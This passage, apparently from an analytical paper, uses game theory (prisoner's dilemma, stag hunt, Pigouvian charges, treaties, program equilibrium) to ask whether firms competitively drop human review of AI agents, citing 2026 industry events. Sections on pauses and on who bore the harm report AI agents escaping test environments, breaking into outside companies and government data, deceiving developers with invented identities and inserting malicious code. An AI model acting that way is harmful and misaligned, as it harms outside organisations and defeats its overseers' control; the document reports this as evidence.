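A researcher with data on each lender could separate market selection from deliberate choice. The *Price equation*, which Hendrycks uses to extend natural selection beyond biology, divides a change in an average into the part that comes from some members growing faster than others and the part that comes from changes within each member.

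Firms can change through calculation or imitation. Birch is probably acting on its own forecast if it delegates before Ash has gained any visible advantage, but it may be copying Ash if it waits until Ash has grown. Alchian included imitation in his account because it lets successful practices spread even when nobody understands why they work. Imitation also spreads practices much faster than the failure of careful firms does.

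A fast-growing lender may buy AI to handle its extra applications, in which case growth would cause delegation rather than result from it. Comparing similar lenders before and after some of them gained access to the same AI system would provide better evidence than growth figures alone. Managers can explain in interviews why they changed their practices, but their answers are poor evidence of why some firms survived. Friedman made a similar point about asking octogenarians to account for their long lives.

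The banks mentioned in the background section, such as TD, changed their own procedures, which is an example of deliberate adoption. Reports of these changes do not show whether the banks then outgrew their rivals.

### What each route responds to

Suppose Ash and Birch believe that H is 8, and a study convinces them that it is 12. If both calculate, both will restore human review, because each now expects its own share of the damage to exceed what it gains by delegating. If they simply follow old habits, the study changes nothing. Moral persuasion doesn't help in that case either, because Birch may become more committed to review and still keep shrinking. Information can affect selection only if it changes what someone does, for example by leading borrowers or investors to prefer careful lenders.

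Rules that change relative growth can work on both deliberate choice and market selection, but they may need to be stricter to stop selection. Suppose a regulator charges lenders for delegating in a market of ten lenders with b = 2, g = 3 and H = 8. Calculating lenders keep review if the charge is above b + g − H/n, which is 4.2. To stop delegating lenders from outgrowing careful ones, the charge must be above b + g·n/(n − 1), which is about 5.3. At a charge of 4.5, every lender that calculated correctly would keep review, but a lender that delegated out of habit or misplaced optimism would still gain market share.

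## Arrangements that make restraint stable

A charge on delegating is one way to keep the lenders Ash and Birch from dropping human review. They could also each threaten to retaliate if the other drops it, let an inspector check that both still do it, or leave the decision to software that cooperates only with software like itself. Some of these arrangements change the payoffs, while others change only what the lenders know about each other, so an arrangement that works in one game may have no effect in another.

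### Retaliation

Lenders approve loans every month, so each can respond to what the other did in earlier months. Suppose again that b = 2, g = 3 and H = 8. Each month, a lender gets 0 if both keep review, 1 if it delegates alone and −6 if both delegate. Ash and Birch each follow a *grim trigger* strategy, keeping review until the other delegates and then delegating forever.

Whether this deters a breach depends on the *discount factor* δ, the value today of a payoff of 1 next month. It is close to 1 for a patient lender that expects to stay in business, and lower for one that may soon close. If Ash delegates first, it gains 1 this month but gets −6 instead of 0 in every later month. The breach does not pay if

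1 ≤ 6δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 1/7. Birch's threat is believable because, once Ash is delegating, Birch gets −6 by delegating too and −7 by keeping review.

This assumes that Birch notices the breach within a month. If Birch takes *k* months, Ash gains 1 each month, and the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 1/7. With ten lenders, each has more to gain by delegating alone, so all of them must be more patient.

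| Months before rivals notice | Lowest δ with two lenders | Lowest δ with ten lenders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 60 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A lender that is sure to survive and discounts the future at 10% a year has a monthly discount factor of about 0.992, which is just high enough even for the last row. If the lender also has a 5% chance of closing each month, its factor drops to about 0.94, which is too low for that row.

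False alarms may be a bigger problem than impatience. If Birch wrongly concludes in 2% of months that Ash has delegated, a grim trigger ends cooperation after about four years on average. If the lenders instead retaliated for only one month, such mistakes would reduce each lender's average payoff by about 0.12 a month. One month of retaliation still deters a breach that Birch notices at once, as long as δ is at least 1/6. It does not deter a breach that stays hidden for six months, because Ash would gain 1 in each of those months before losing 6 in the month of retaliation.

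Retaliation also damages the oversight that both lenders want to keep. A lender that drops review for a month can restore it only if its loan officers are still on the payroll.

### A race that ends

Retaliation fails to deter delegation if everyone knows when the game will end. In the last month, neither lender has any retaliation to fear, so both delegate. Because both will delegate in the last month regardless, neither has anything to lose by delegating in the month before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, so both delegate from the start.

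A race to AGI has an end, but nobody knows when it will come. In the repeated version of the RAND model, Abraham and colleagues let two countries choose in every round whether to accelerate. AGI fails to arrive in a given round with probability *p*. Until it arrives, the countries earn returns on the AI they already have. Each earns C if both stay at the baseline and D if both accelerate, and a country that accelerates alone earns F. Let G stand for (0.5 − x)(A − B), the gain from a better chance of coming first. If both countries use a grim trigger, restraint holds when

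c + (C − D)·*p*/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*)G + *p*(F − D).

The left side is the loss from a breach. Both countries will accelerate from then on, so they are sure to incur the danger c, and they also lose the difference between C and D for as long as the race is expected to last. The right side is what the breaching country gains in the first round of the breach. That country has a better chance of winning if AGI arrives in that round, and earns extra returns if it does not.

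The earlier example with G = 2 and c = 1 was a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose only once. If all the interim returns are equal, the condition becomes 1 > 2(1 − *p*), so the countries can sustain restraint as long as AGI has less than a 50% chance of arriving in the next round. The model keeps *p* fixed, but if the countries expected AGI to become imminent at some point, each would expect the agreement to collapse then, which would weaken it beforehand.

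When AGI is far off, the interim returns matter most. Abraham and colleagues find that stable cooperation is possible for a large enough *p* if C is greater than D. But faster development may bring better products sooner, which could make D greater than C. With D − C = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, restraint would mean that each country forgoes 4.5 in returns over the expected course of the race, far more than the danger of 1 that it avoids.

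Lenders have no final round, but they cannot see whether a rival's officers read the files. Abraham and colleagues point out that punishment works only if countries can detect a breach, and lenders face the same problem.

### Verification and conditional promises

Verification changes how sure Ash is that Birch is careful, which is what a stag hunt requires, even though it changes no payoff by itself. In the earlier stag hunt, where the first lender to delegate does 6 in damage to each, Ash should keep review only if it is more than five-sixths sure that Birch is careful. Suppose Ash starts out 60% sure, and an inspector who catches a delegating lender 80% of the time and never accuses a careful one visits Birch. If the inspector finds nothing, Ash can be 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 88%, sure. That is more than five-sixths, so this inspection is enough to make restraint Ash's best choice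 even though it is imperfect.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same report doesn't change Ash's best choice, because Ash gains 1 by delegating no matter how sure it is that Birch will hold back. Inspection helps there only if detected breaches lead to a penalty or retaliation.

A conditional promise has the same limits. In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause development if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) lists Anthropic's conditions. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. The terms would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Verification must also ensure that no one uses the slowdown to get ahead in secret, according to a passage quoted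 in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*.

Such a promise is believable only if the developer prefers a joint pause to racing while the others pause. Felstead contrasts Anthropic's conditions with a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, that asked all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would.

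### Treaties that need enough members

A treaty can make joining safe by taking effect only after a minimum number of parties have signed. Suppose ten lenders, with b = 2, g = 3 and H = 8, write a treaty that binds them only if all ten sign. Every lender then has reason to sign, because a lender loses nothing by signing if another refuses, and if all sign, each gets 0 instead of −6.

The treaty still has to survive a breach. If Ash left the treaty of ten, the other nine could not credibly threaten to drop review too, because each gets −1.1 by keeping it and −6 if they all drop it. In a treaty of five, the threat is credible because if one member leaves, the remaining four get −6.8 each by keeping review and would be better off dropping it. The treaty of five is therefore self-enforcing, but it leaves half the market delegating.

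Greater harm makes a self-enforcing treaty smaller. At H = 30, two careful lenders do better than they would if everyone delegated, so any larger group would carry on after a member left, and only a treaty of two is self-enforcing. The economist Scott Barrett found a similar pattern in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), where many countries can sustain an agreement only when full cooperation would gain them little. In a stag hunt, by contrast, a treaty that includes everyone is stable because no member gains by leaving.

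### Charges and liability

A regulator can change the payoffs directly. When Ash delegates, it takes g from its rivals and imposes H(n − 1)/n in damage on them. A charge equal to the total,

g + H(n − 1)/n,

makes Ash take both effects into account. Ash's gain from delegating falls from b + g − H/n to b − H, so Ash delegates only when this benefits the lenders as a group. Economists call this a *Pigouvian tax*, after the economist Arthur Pigou. With two lenders, b = 2, g = 3 and H = 8, the charge is 3 + 4 = 7. With ten, it is 10.2.

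In the two-lender example, any charge above 1 would be enough to make both keep review. The exact amount matters because b can change without the regulator knowing. If b rose to 5, a charge of 2 would be too low to stop harmful delegation. If b rose to 9, delegating would benefit the lenders as a group, but a charge of 10 would prevent it. A charge of 7 would lead to the right choice in both cases. This assumes that only the lenders' interests count. If each act of delegating also gave borrowers a net benefit of 2, the right charge would be 5.

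Liability makes a lender pay for damage after it happens. If Ash had to compensate its rivals for their share of H, it would bear all 8 and would keep review. But courts do not normally award damages for customers lost to a faster competitor, so liability does not reduce the relative gain g. At H = 4, the lenders are still in a prisoner's dilemma, but full liability would not stop Ash from delegating, because it would gain 5 and pay only 4. The same is true whenever H lies between b and b + g.

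Liability also requires proof of who caused the damage, which is difficult when many lenders have gradually weakened the same pool of skilled reviewers. And a lender can't pay more than it owns. Suppose H = 8 represents a 10% chance of a credit collapse that costs 80. A lender with assets of 20 would expect to pay only 2, less than the 5 it gains.

Compulsory insurance for the full 80 could solve this last problem, but only if the premium depends on whether the lender keeps review. If an insurer charges a delegating lender 8 more than one that keeps review, delegating no longer pays. If it charges both the same, the premium lowers their profits without changing their choice. The insurer must therefore be able to tell effective review from a quick signature. Insurance also covers only losses that lead to a claim, which excludes a town's loss of experienced credit officers.

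### Six policies in the layoff trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies against the excess automation in their model. For the seven-firm example, where automating a task saves a firm 0.7 and removes 0.35 from the sector's sales, their formulas give these results:

| Policy | Firms automate | Best for firms jointly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Retraining that doubles the share of lost pay workers recover, to 60% | 67% | 50% |
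| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Firms hand all their profits to workers | 61% | 35% |
| Agreement among four of the seven firms | 50% (members only) | 35% |
| Tax of 0.30 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income adds the same amount to spending and a profit tax takes the same share of profits however much firms automate, so neither affects whether automating one more task raises profit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that a basic income could widen the gap if higher sales attracted more firms to the sector.

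Retraining and profit-sharing affect the decision because they return some of the lost spending to the sector, but not all of it. Firms would not share profits voluntarily, because when one of the seven firms gives workers a dollar, they spend 50 cents in the sector and the firm gets back only about 7 cents. Bargaining between a firm and its own workers fails because the harm that the firm ignores falls on the owners of rival firms, who are not part of the negotiation.

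The automation tax closes the gap because it charges each firm for the six sevenths of the lost sales that fall on its rivals. The tax corresponds to the term H(n − 1)/n in the charge for lenders. If AI also produced 10% more than a person, firms would gain market share by automating. The tax would then have to rise from 0.30 to about 0.45, and the extra 0.15 corresponds to g.

The tax does not have to be exact. Half of it would bring automation down to 50% and recover three quarters of the lost profits, because the first reductions are the most valuable. But firms would have reason to oppose the tax unless they got the revenue back, because the full tax costs each firm 0.105 per unit of work, while restraint raises its profit by only 0.045. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the revenue on retraining, which would lower the tax needed later.

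They judge each policy only by whether it corrects the lost demand, but acknowledge that each has other benefits and drawbacks. They also argue that a tax authority could estimate automation from payroll records and purchases. Lost oversight is harder to detect, because a loan officer who stops reading files stays on the payroll.

### Minimum levels of review

A regulator could instead require each lender to have an officer read a minimum share of files. No lender could then delegate everything, so none would have to trust its rivals to hold back.

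A minimum review requirement and a charge on delegation have different effects when conditions change. In the earlier example, b ranges evenly from 0 to 10 across a lender's tasks, with g = 3 and H = 8. Each of two lenders would delegate 90% of its tasks, although delegating 20% would be best for the pair. Requiring each lender to review 80% of its tasks would achieve the best result, as would charging 7 per delegated task.

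| Change | Best share to delegate | Share delegated under the 80% rule | Share delegated under the charge of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Better AI adds 4 to b on every task | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Fiercer rivalry raises g from 3 to 6 | 20% | 20% | 50% |

The charge adapts to better technology, while the rule holds when competition becomes fiercer. A regulator that expects both could combine them.

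Either policy will fail if the regulator checks compliance only by counting signatures. Officers become more expensive to motivate as AI errors become rarer, so lenders have a growing incentive to meet a minimum only on paper. Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant errors, and an examiner could do the same by slipping faulty files into a lender's queue and seeing how many its officers catch.

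### Software that cooperates on the lenders' behalf

Agents might also make restraint stable by reading each other's instructions. In *Program equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz lets each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses a move. Suppose Ash and Birch each submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, keep review; otherwise delegate." Both keep review and get 0. If Ash submits anything else, Birch's program delegates and Ash gets at most −6. Neither lender can then get the payoff of 1 for delegating alone, so they can cooperate even if they play only once.

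The arrangement is fragile. The programs must be identical, so two lenders that both want to cooperate may fail to if one program has an extra space. Mutual delegation remains an equilibrium, because if both lenders submit programs that always delegate, neither gains by changing its own. Each lender must also know that the program its rival has shown is the one the rival is running.

The lenders could instead let one intermediary, such as a platform, act for both. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) studies which outcomes an intermediary can sustain when players are free to opt out. A weak intermediary cannot punish a player that leaves. If it keeps review for both lenders and Ash opts out, it still keeps review for Birch, so Ash gets 1 by delegating. In a prisoner's dilemma, a weak intermediary therefore cannot improve on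 mutual delegation. A strong intermediary would respond by delegating for Birch, which would leave Ash with −6, so Ash prefers to stay. In a stag hunt, even a weak intermediary can sustain mutual restraint because nobody gains by leaving.

An intermediary strong enough to protect review could also run a cartel. In the earlier example where managers choose loan volumes, it could cut lending from 10 loans each to 7.5, raising each lender's profit from 100 to 112.5 at the borrowers' expense. Ash would leave the cartel and lend more unless the intermediary could respond by making so many loans for Birch that the margin disappeared. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg warn that delegating to AI agents and platforms makes such conditional plans practical on a large scale.

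They also identify games in which even a strong intermediary can sustain only one outcome. Each player must be able to guarantee itself its payoff from that outcome by doing its own part, and every other outcome must lower the players' total payoff. Mutual restraint between Ash and Birch fails the first condition because a careful lender can end up with −7. It would meet both conditions if a lender that delegated alone had to pay its careful rival 7, the same amount as the correcting charge. Regulators could similarly protect competitive lending by fining cartel behaviour. According to Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, such targeted fines can often be much smaller than those needed to make competing a dominant strategy.

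### Calls for a slowdown and OpenAI's pauses

In 2026, AI developers tried or proposed several of these arrangements. Their efforts concern building AI rather than delegating to it, but they show how real competitors respond to similar incentives.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The signatories ask the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. But the signatories would feel the same pressure in a stag hunt if they expected their rivals to race. The statement doesn't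 change the labs' payoffs. The tools would assure each lab that its rivals were slowing down too, which is enough only if the labs would honour a joint slowdown.

OpenAI has paused model training on its own. After its agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause, according to Axios. In September, Fortune reported a second pause after another escape. That pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

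These pauses did not change what rivals would gain by continuing. The best explanation is that OpenAI expected to benefit less from training, because a lab that cannot contain its agents faces legal, security and reputational risks. The pauses show that a lab can stop briefly without an agreement, but not that it could sustain a long pause. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a unilateral pause would mainly change which lab is in front.

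### The antitrust dispute

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind said the same day that they agreed. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the companies, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may slow down by itself but object to an agreement that replaces "individual accountability" with "collective restraint".

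According to Felstead, American courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering any justification. A joint pause by competing companies could count as an agreement to limit output. In a case about engineers who had banned competitive bidding, the Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition endangered public safety. Felstead points out that commitments, notification, verification and penalties for defecting would make a pause effective but would also help prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

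Legal risk therefore lowers R, the payoff for mutual restraint, when the parties reach it by agreement. The payoffs in the earlier stag hunt were T = −1, R = 0, P = −4 and S = −9. An expected legal cost of 1.5 for each party would lower R to −1.5 and turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. The threat of a lawsuit can have this effect even if the companies would eventually win.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. A waiver would restore R to its original value, which would be enough in a stag hunt but would not remove the temptation to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. A law that required all developers to stop at a specified level of danger could restore R, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, as Felstead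 notes, and could also remove the temptation by penalising defectors.

The subscribers' concern is reasonable in principle, because rivals can gain from an agreement that costs their customers more. Felstead also opposes a general exemption and prefers a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

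### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave
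- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. On 3 December, they set dates for the first steps, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they aim to have the board committees review compliance.

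The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei called it only "a start". Breaking it carries no new legal penalty, so it deters defection only through the damage a public breach would do to a company's reputation. The accord mentions possible future laws, and companies that expect them may already have more reason to comply.

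Audits could reassure rivals, but the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so rivals do not learn whether the controls work unless the company shares the results. The accord also does not commit anyone to slow down, so even a perfect audit would show that a competitor was following its safety procedures, not that it was holding back.

The accord would affect firms that use AI mainly by making agents more reliable. Like better alignment, greater reliability would make Ash and Birch more willing to delegate, so they might have more need of a charge or a minimum level of review.

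## Whether competitive delegation is a real dilemma

Ash and Birch need a charge or a minimum level of review only if they are in a dilemma. A dilemma requires that each lender gain by delegating regardless of what its rival does, that most of the harm fall on someone else, and that both lenders still prefer that neither delegated. Critics dispute whether each condition holds for AI.

### Where the harm has to fall

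The illustrative model divides the shared harm H equally among the principals, but real harm can fall on them unequally. Suppose b = 2 and g = 3, and each act of delegating causes a harm of 8.

| Who bears the damage | A lender's gain from delegating | Payoff to each if both delegate | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender that delegates | −3 | −6 | Harmony |
| Both lenders equally | 1 | −6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
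| The rival lender | 5 | −6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Borrowers | 5 | 2 | Deadlock |

With these numbers, the lenders are in a dilemma only if a lender that delegates bears less than 5 of the damage and the two lenders together bear more than 2. Evidence that AI agents harm outsiders is therefore not enough to show that the lenders are in a dilemma.

### Davidson's objections

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues' argument that competition could gradually take power away from everyone. He thinks its most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite technically aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

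Davidson doubts that the most powerful people would let this happen. By his account, dozens of people control the few countries and AI companies that matter most. They would deal with each other repeatedly, and cooperation can be stable in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Truthful AI advisers would warn them of a coming catastrophe and help them reach an agreement. Because the danger would build slowly, they would also have time to respond.

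Davidson also questions whether restraint is better, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might govern better in all these respects. He compares leaving decisions to humans when such an AI is available to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and says refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

Davidson's objections imply different games. If a few leaders can cooperate because they meet repeatedly, they still face a dilemma, but one they can probably solve. The game is a deadlock, with no dilemma to solve, if handing decisions to aligned AI makes everyone better off. The argument about repeated dealings is stronger for heads of state than for lenders, because there are many more lenders and none of them can see whether a rival's officers read the files.

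### Replies from the paper's defenders

Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, replied that the person nominally in charge of a state or large company often serves it more than they control it. He expects institutions to align AI with their own interests rather than their leaders'. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power through rebellion and an execution, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

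If Kulveit is right, the institution is the principal in the delegation game, and its payoffs may not include what its leaders could lose. Davidson asks why those leaders would not foresee those losses and change the AI's goals.

Another of the paper's authors gave reasons why well-informed leaders might still fail to cooperate. They may disagree about how to divide the gains, since there is no obviously correct split. They may also knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as being rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AI takes over. A leader who discounts the future at 3% a year would refuse only if the loss a century from now were more than 19 times the gain today. If all the leaders were this impatient, they would be in a deadlock, and later generations would bear the harm. Patient leaders could still face a dilemma, because they would have to keep up with impatient rivals to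 stay in power.

Another reply was that political leaders may not use good advice from truthful AI advisers even when it is available, since leaders regularly appoint or listen to bad advisers today.

Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own position. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms selling customised AI. In this scenario, most customers prefer AI that flatters them, so some companies stop offering truthful AI on certain topics. Countries cannot verify each other's commitments, because that would require one country's AI to inspect the other's code and training data, and neither trusts the other's AI to keep secrets. Davidson found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely on such a scale.

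The two sides came closest to agreeing about how much performance is lost by making AI safer. One author expects safer AI to perform considerably worse, so competition could prevent companies from using it even after researchers had learned how to build it. Davidson accepted that competition could push people to hand power to misaligned AI, but he would classify this as a misalignment problem. That classification doesn't change the choice Ash and Birch face. If the less trustworthy of two agents earns a lender more and does more damage to the market, choosing that agent has the same payoffs as delegating in the basic game.

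### Who has borne the harm so far

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model did badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions to finish a task.

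The delay hurt OpenAI. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and the news came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers. The company apparently expected a release to hurt it even more, which suggests that a developer bears a substantial part of the harm from an unreliable agent. But OpenAI may also have wanted to protect other people or to avoid regulation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

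Other incidents harmed outsiders. Beaumont reports that OpenAI's agents accessed government websites without authorisation. They also accessed Australian government medical data, and Jackson writes that OpenAI seemingly did not tell officials for weeks. Models from Anthropic and Meta entered the systems of real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

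Holding back one model also did not make the models already on sale safe. Jackson cites simulations by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra, which had already been released, carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In these simulations, it invented identities to deceive software developers and put malicious code into open-source projects.

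The real incidents mostly harmed parties other than competing AI developers. That alone would fit a deadlock among developers in which outsiders bear the harm, but OpenAI also bore some of it. Besides pausing training, the company kept its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its new safeguards add 20% to the computing overhead of development, according to eWeek.

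Some of the harm may also have reached OpenAI's rivals. TechSpot reports that Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down, which could affect developers whose agents had attacked nobody. Jackson also sees signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Principals share this kind of political and financial damage, so it could turn the deadlock into a dilemma, but nobody has estimated how large the damage is.

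As of April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework also included a clause under which the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). A company that expected restraint to be best whatever its rivals did would not need such a clause. The clause fits a stag hunt, or a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the company retaliates.

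All this evidence concerns developing and selling AI, and sudden harms that somebody noticed. The gradual loss of shared oversight may cause no incident that would make a firm reconsider. The historian Yuval Noah Harari describes this danger in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). His biggest fear is that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Lenders would suffer from this too, but Ash could not trace its share of the damage back to the files its own officers stopped reading.

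### Whether delegating pays

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. This shows that Anthropic finds it worthwhile to automate writing code. Delegating here means dropping human review, and the figure does not show that Anthropic gains by doing that. If engineers read and understand the code before using it, they still decide whether to use it.

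Whether it is worth dropping review depends largely on how often agents fail. Suppose a company gives its agents 100 tasks, and checking each result takes a person half an hour and catches every failure. Skipping the checks saves 50 hours, which is worthwhile only if the uncaught failures lose the company less than 50 hours in total.

| Success rate | Failures in 100 tasks | Skipping review pays if each missed failure costs less than |
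|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 40 minutes |
| 50% | 50 | 1 hour |
| 80% | 20 | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 95% | 5 | 10 hours |

If agents succeed only 50% of the time, a company would usually want to keep review out of self-interest, unless most failures were obvious without a check. This corresponds to the harmony case in the lender example, where each lender's own interest matches the shared interest. As agents improve, skipping review becomes attractive even when a missed failure wastes a full working day, and the harm to others starts to matter.

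Rivalry can make it worthwhile to drop review sooner, because doing so can bring a gain relative to competitors. For example, Jackson argues that OpenAI's delay gave Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which were behind, a huge incentive to ignore safety concerns and release their latest models.

The private benefits of delegating can also grow slowly. A capable agent may save a bank little until the bank has changed its records, contracts and staffing. This delay would give regulators more time to act. But a slow change can still end in a dilemma, and a bank that expects its rivals to delegate may start delegating before it saves anything, to avoid falling behind later.

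How much a firm saves by dropping review also depends on how easy the results are to check. When checking is easy, dropping it saves little. Dropping it saves more on open-ended work, which is harder to check, but agents may also make more mistakes there. The private benefit may therefore be largest for work in between, where agents are fairly reliable and checking is still slow.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

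Even if delegating benefits the principal who does it and harms the others, the principals face a dilemma only if they would rather all hold back than all delegate. In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised the subject in an October lecture at Harvard, which he adapted into the essay *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said the industry largely accepts a future in which AI increasingly controls governments and companies. He said people accept it because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good.

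Those two reasons correspond to different games. Someone who thinks the handover is bad but inevitable is describing a prisoner's dilemma, or a stag hunt in which nobody trusts the others, while someone who thinks it is good is describing a deadlock.

Both views exist inside the industry. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. The employee did not prefer this outcome but saw no alternative once superintelligence exists. Teslo adds that many people in San Francisco regard handing control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, though this is one writer's estimate and not a survey result.

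*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. As an example, supporters of this view say that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI.

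Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without making different products. Williams doubts Amodei's denial, partly because other leaders at Anthropic have supported a handover more explicitly.

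Public statements by competing executives are weak evidence of what their companies prefer. Anthropic had sold shares to the public only the week before, and some AI leaders privately feared that talk of a handover was adding to a political backlash. But the arguments show how people can agree about the facts and still disagree about which game they are in. Amodei said that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Someone who counts the loss of self-determination as a harm will put H higher than someone who counts only accidents and lost skills, and so may see a prisoner's dilemma where the other person sees a deadlock.

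The distinction between governing and completing tasks is also hard to maintain when many principals delegate at once. Each approval by Ash's agent is a task, and nobody votes to let AI run the credit market. But if every lender delegates, AI decides which businesses in the town can borrow. Someone could reasonably welcome each of these decisions and still object to the result, so asking people about individual tasks won't show whether they prefer joint restraint.

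### Five settings compared

The game also depends on what the principals are delegating. A firm that lets agents answer customers mainly risks their goodwill, whereas AI labs that let agents build the next generation of AI could endanger each other. Amodei has warned that AI systems that develop their successors too autonomously could advance faster than people can control.

Military command may resemble a stag hunt for some leaders and a prisoner's dilemma for others. Mills cites Amodei's remark that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. A country is in a stag hunt if it would hold back as long as its adversaries did. If it would deploy the weapons first to gain an advantage, but would rather neither side had them than both, it faces a prisoner's dilemma.

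The classifications below are judgements based on the models and evidence above, because nobody has measured the payoffs in any of these settings.

| Setting | Most plausible game | Reason | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Deadlock for routine questions, harmony where mistakes drive customers away | Firms save staff time, and errors mostly hurt the firm and its own customers | Error rates with and without review, and how many customers leave after an error |
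| Trading | Prisoner's dilemma over speed | The fastest firm gets the trade, but the firms' relative gains cancel out | How much oversight firms give up for speed, and what one firm's errors cost the others |
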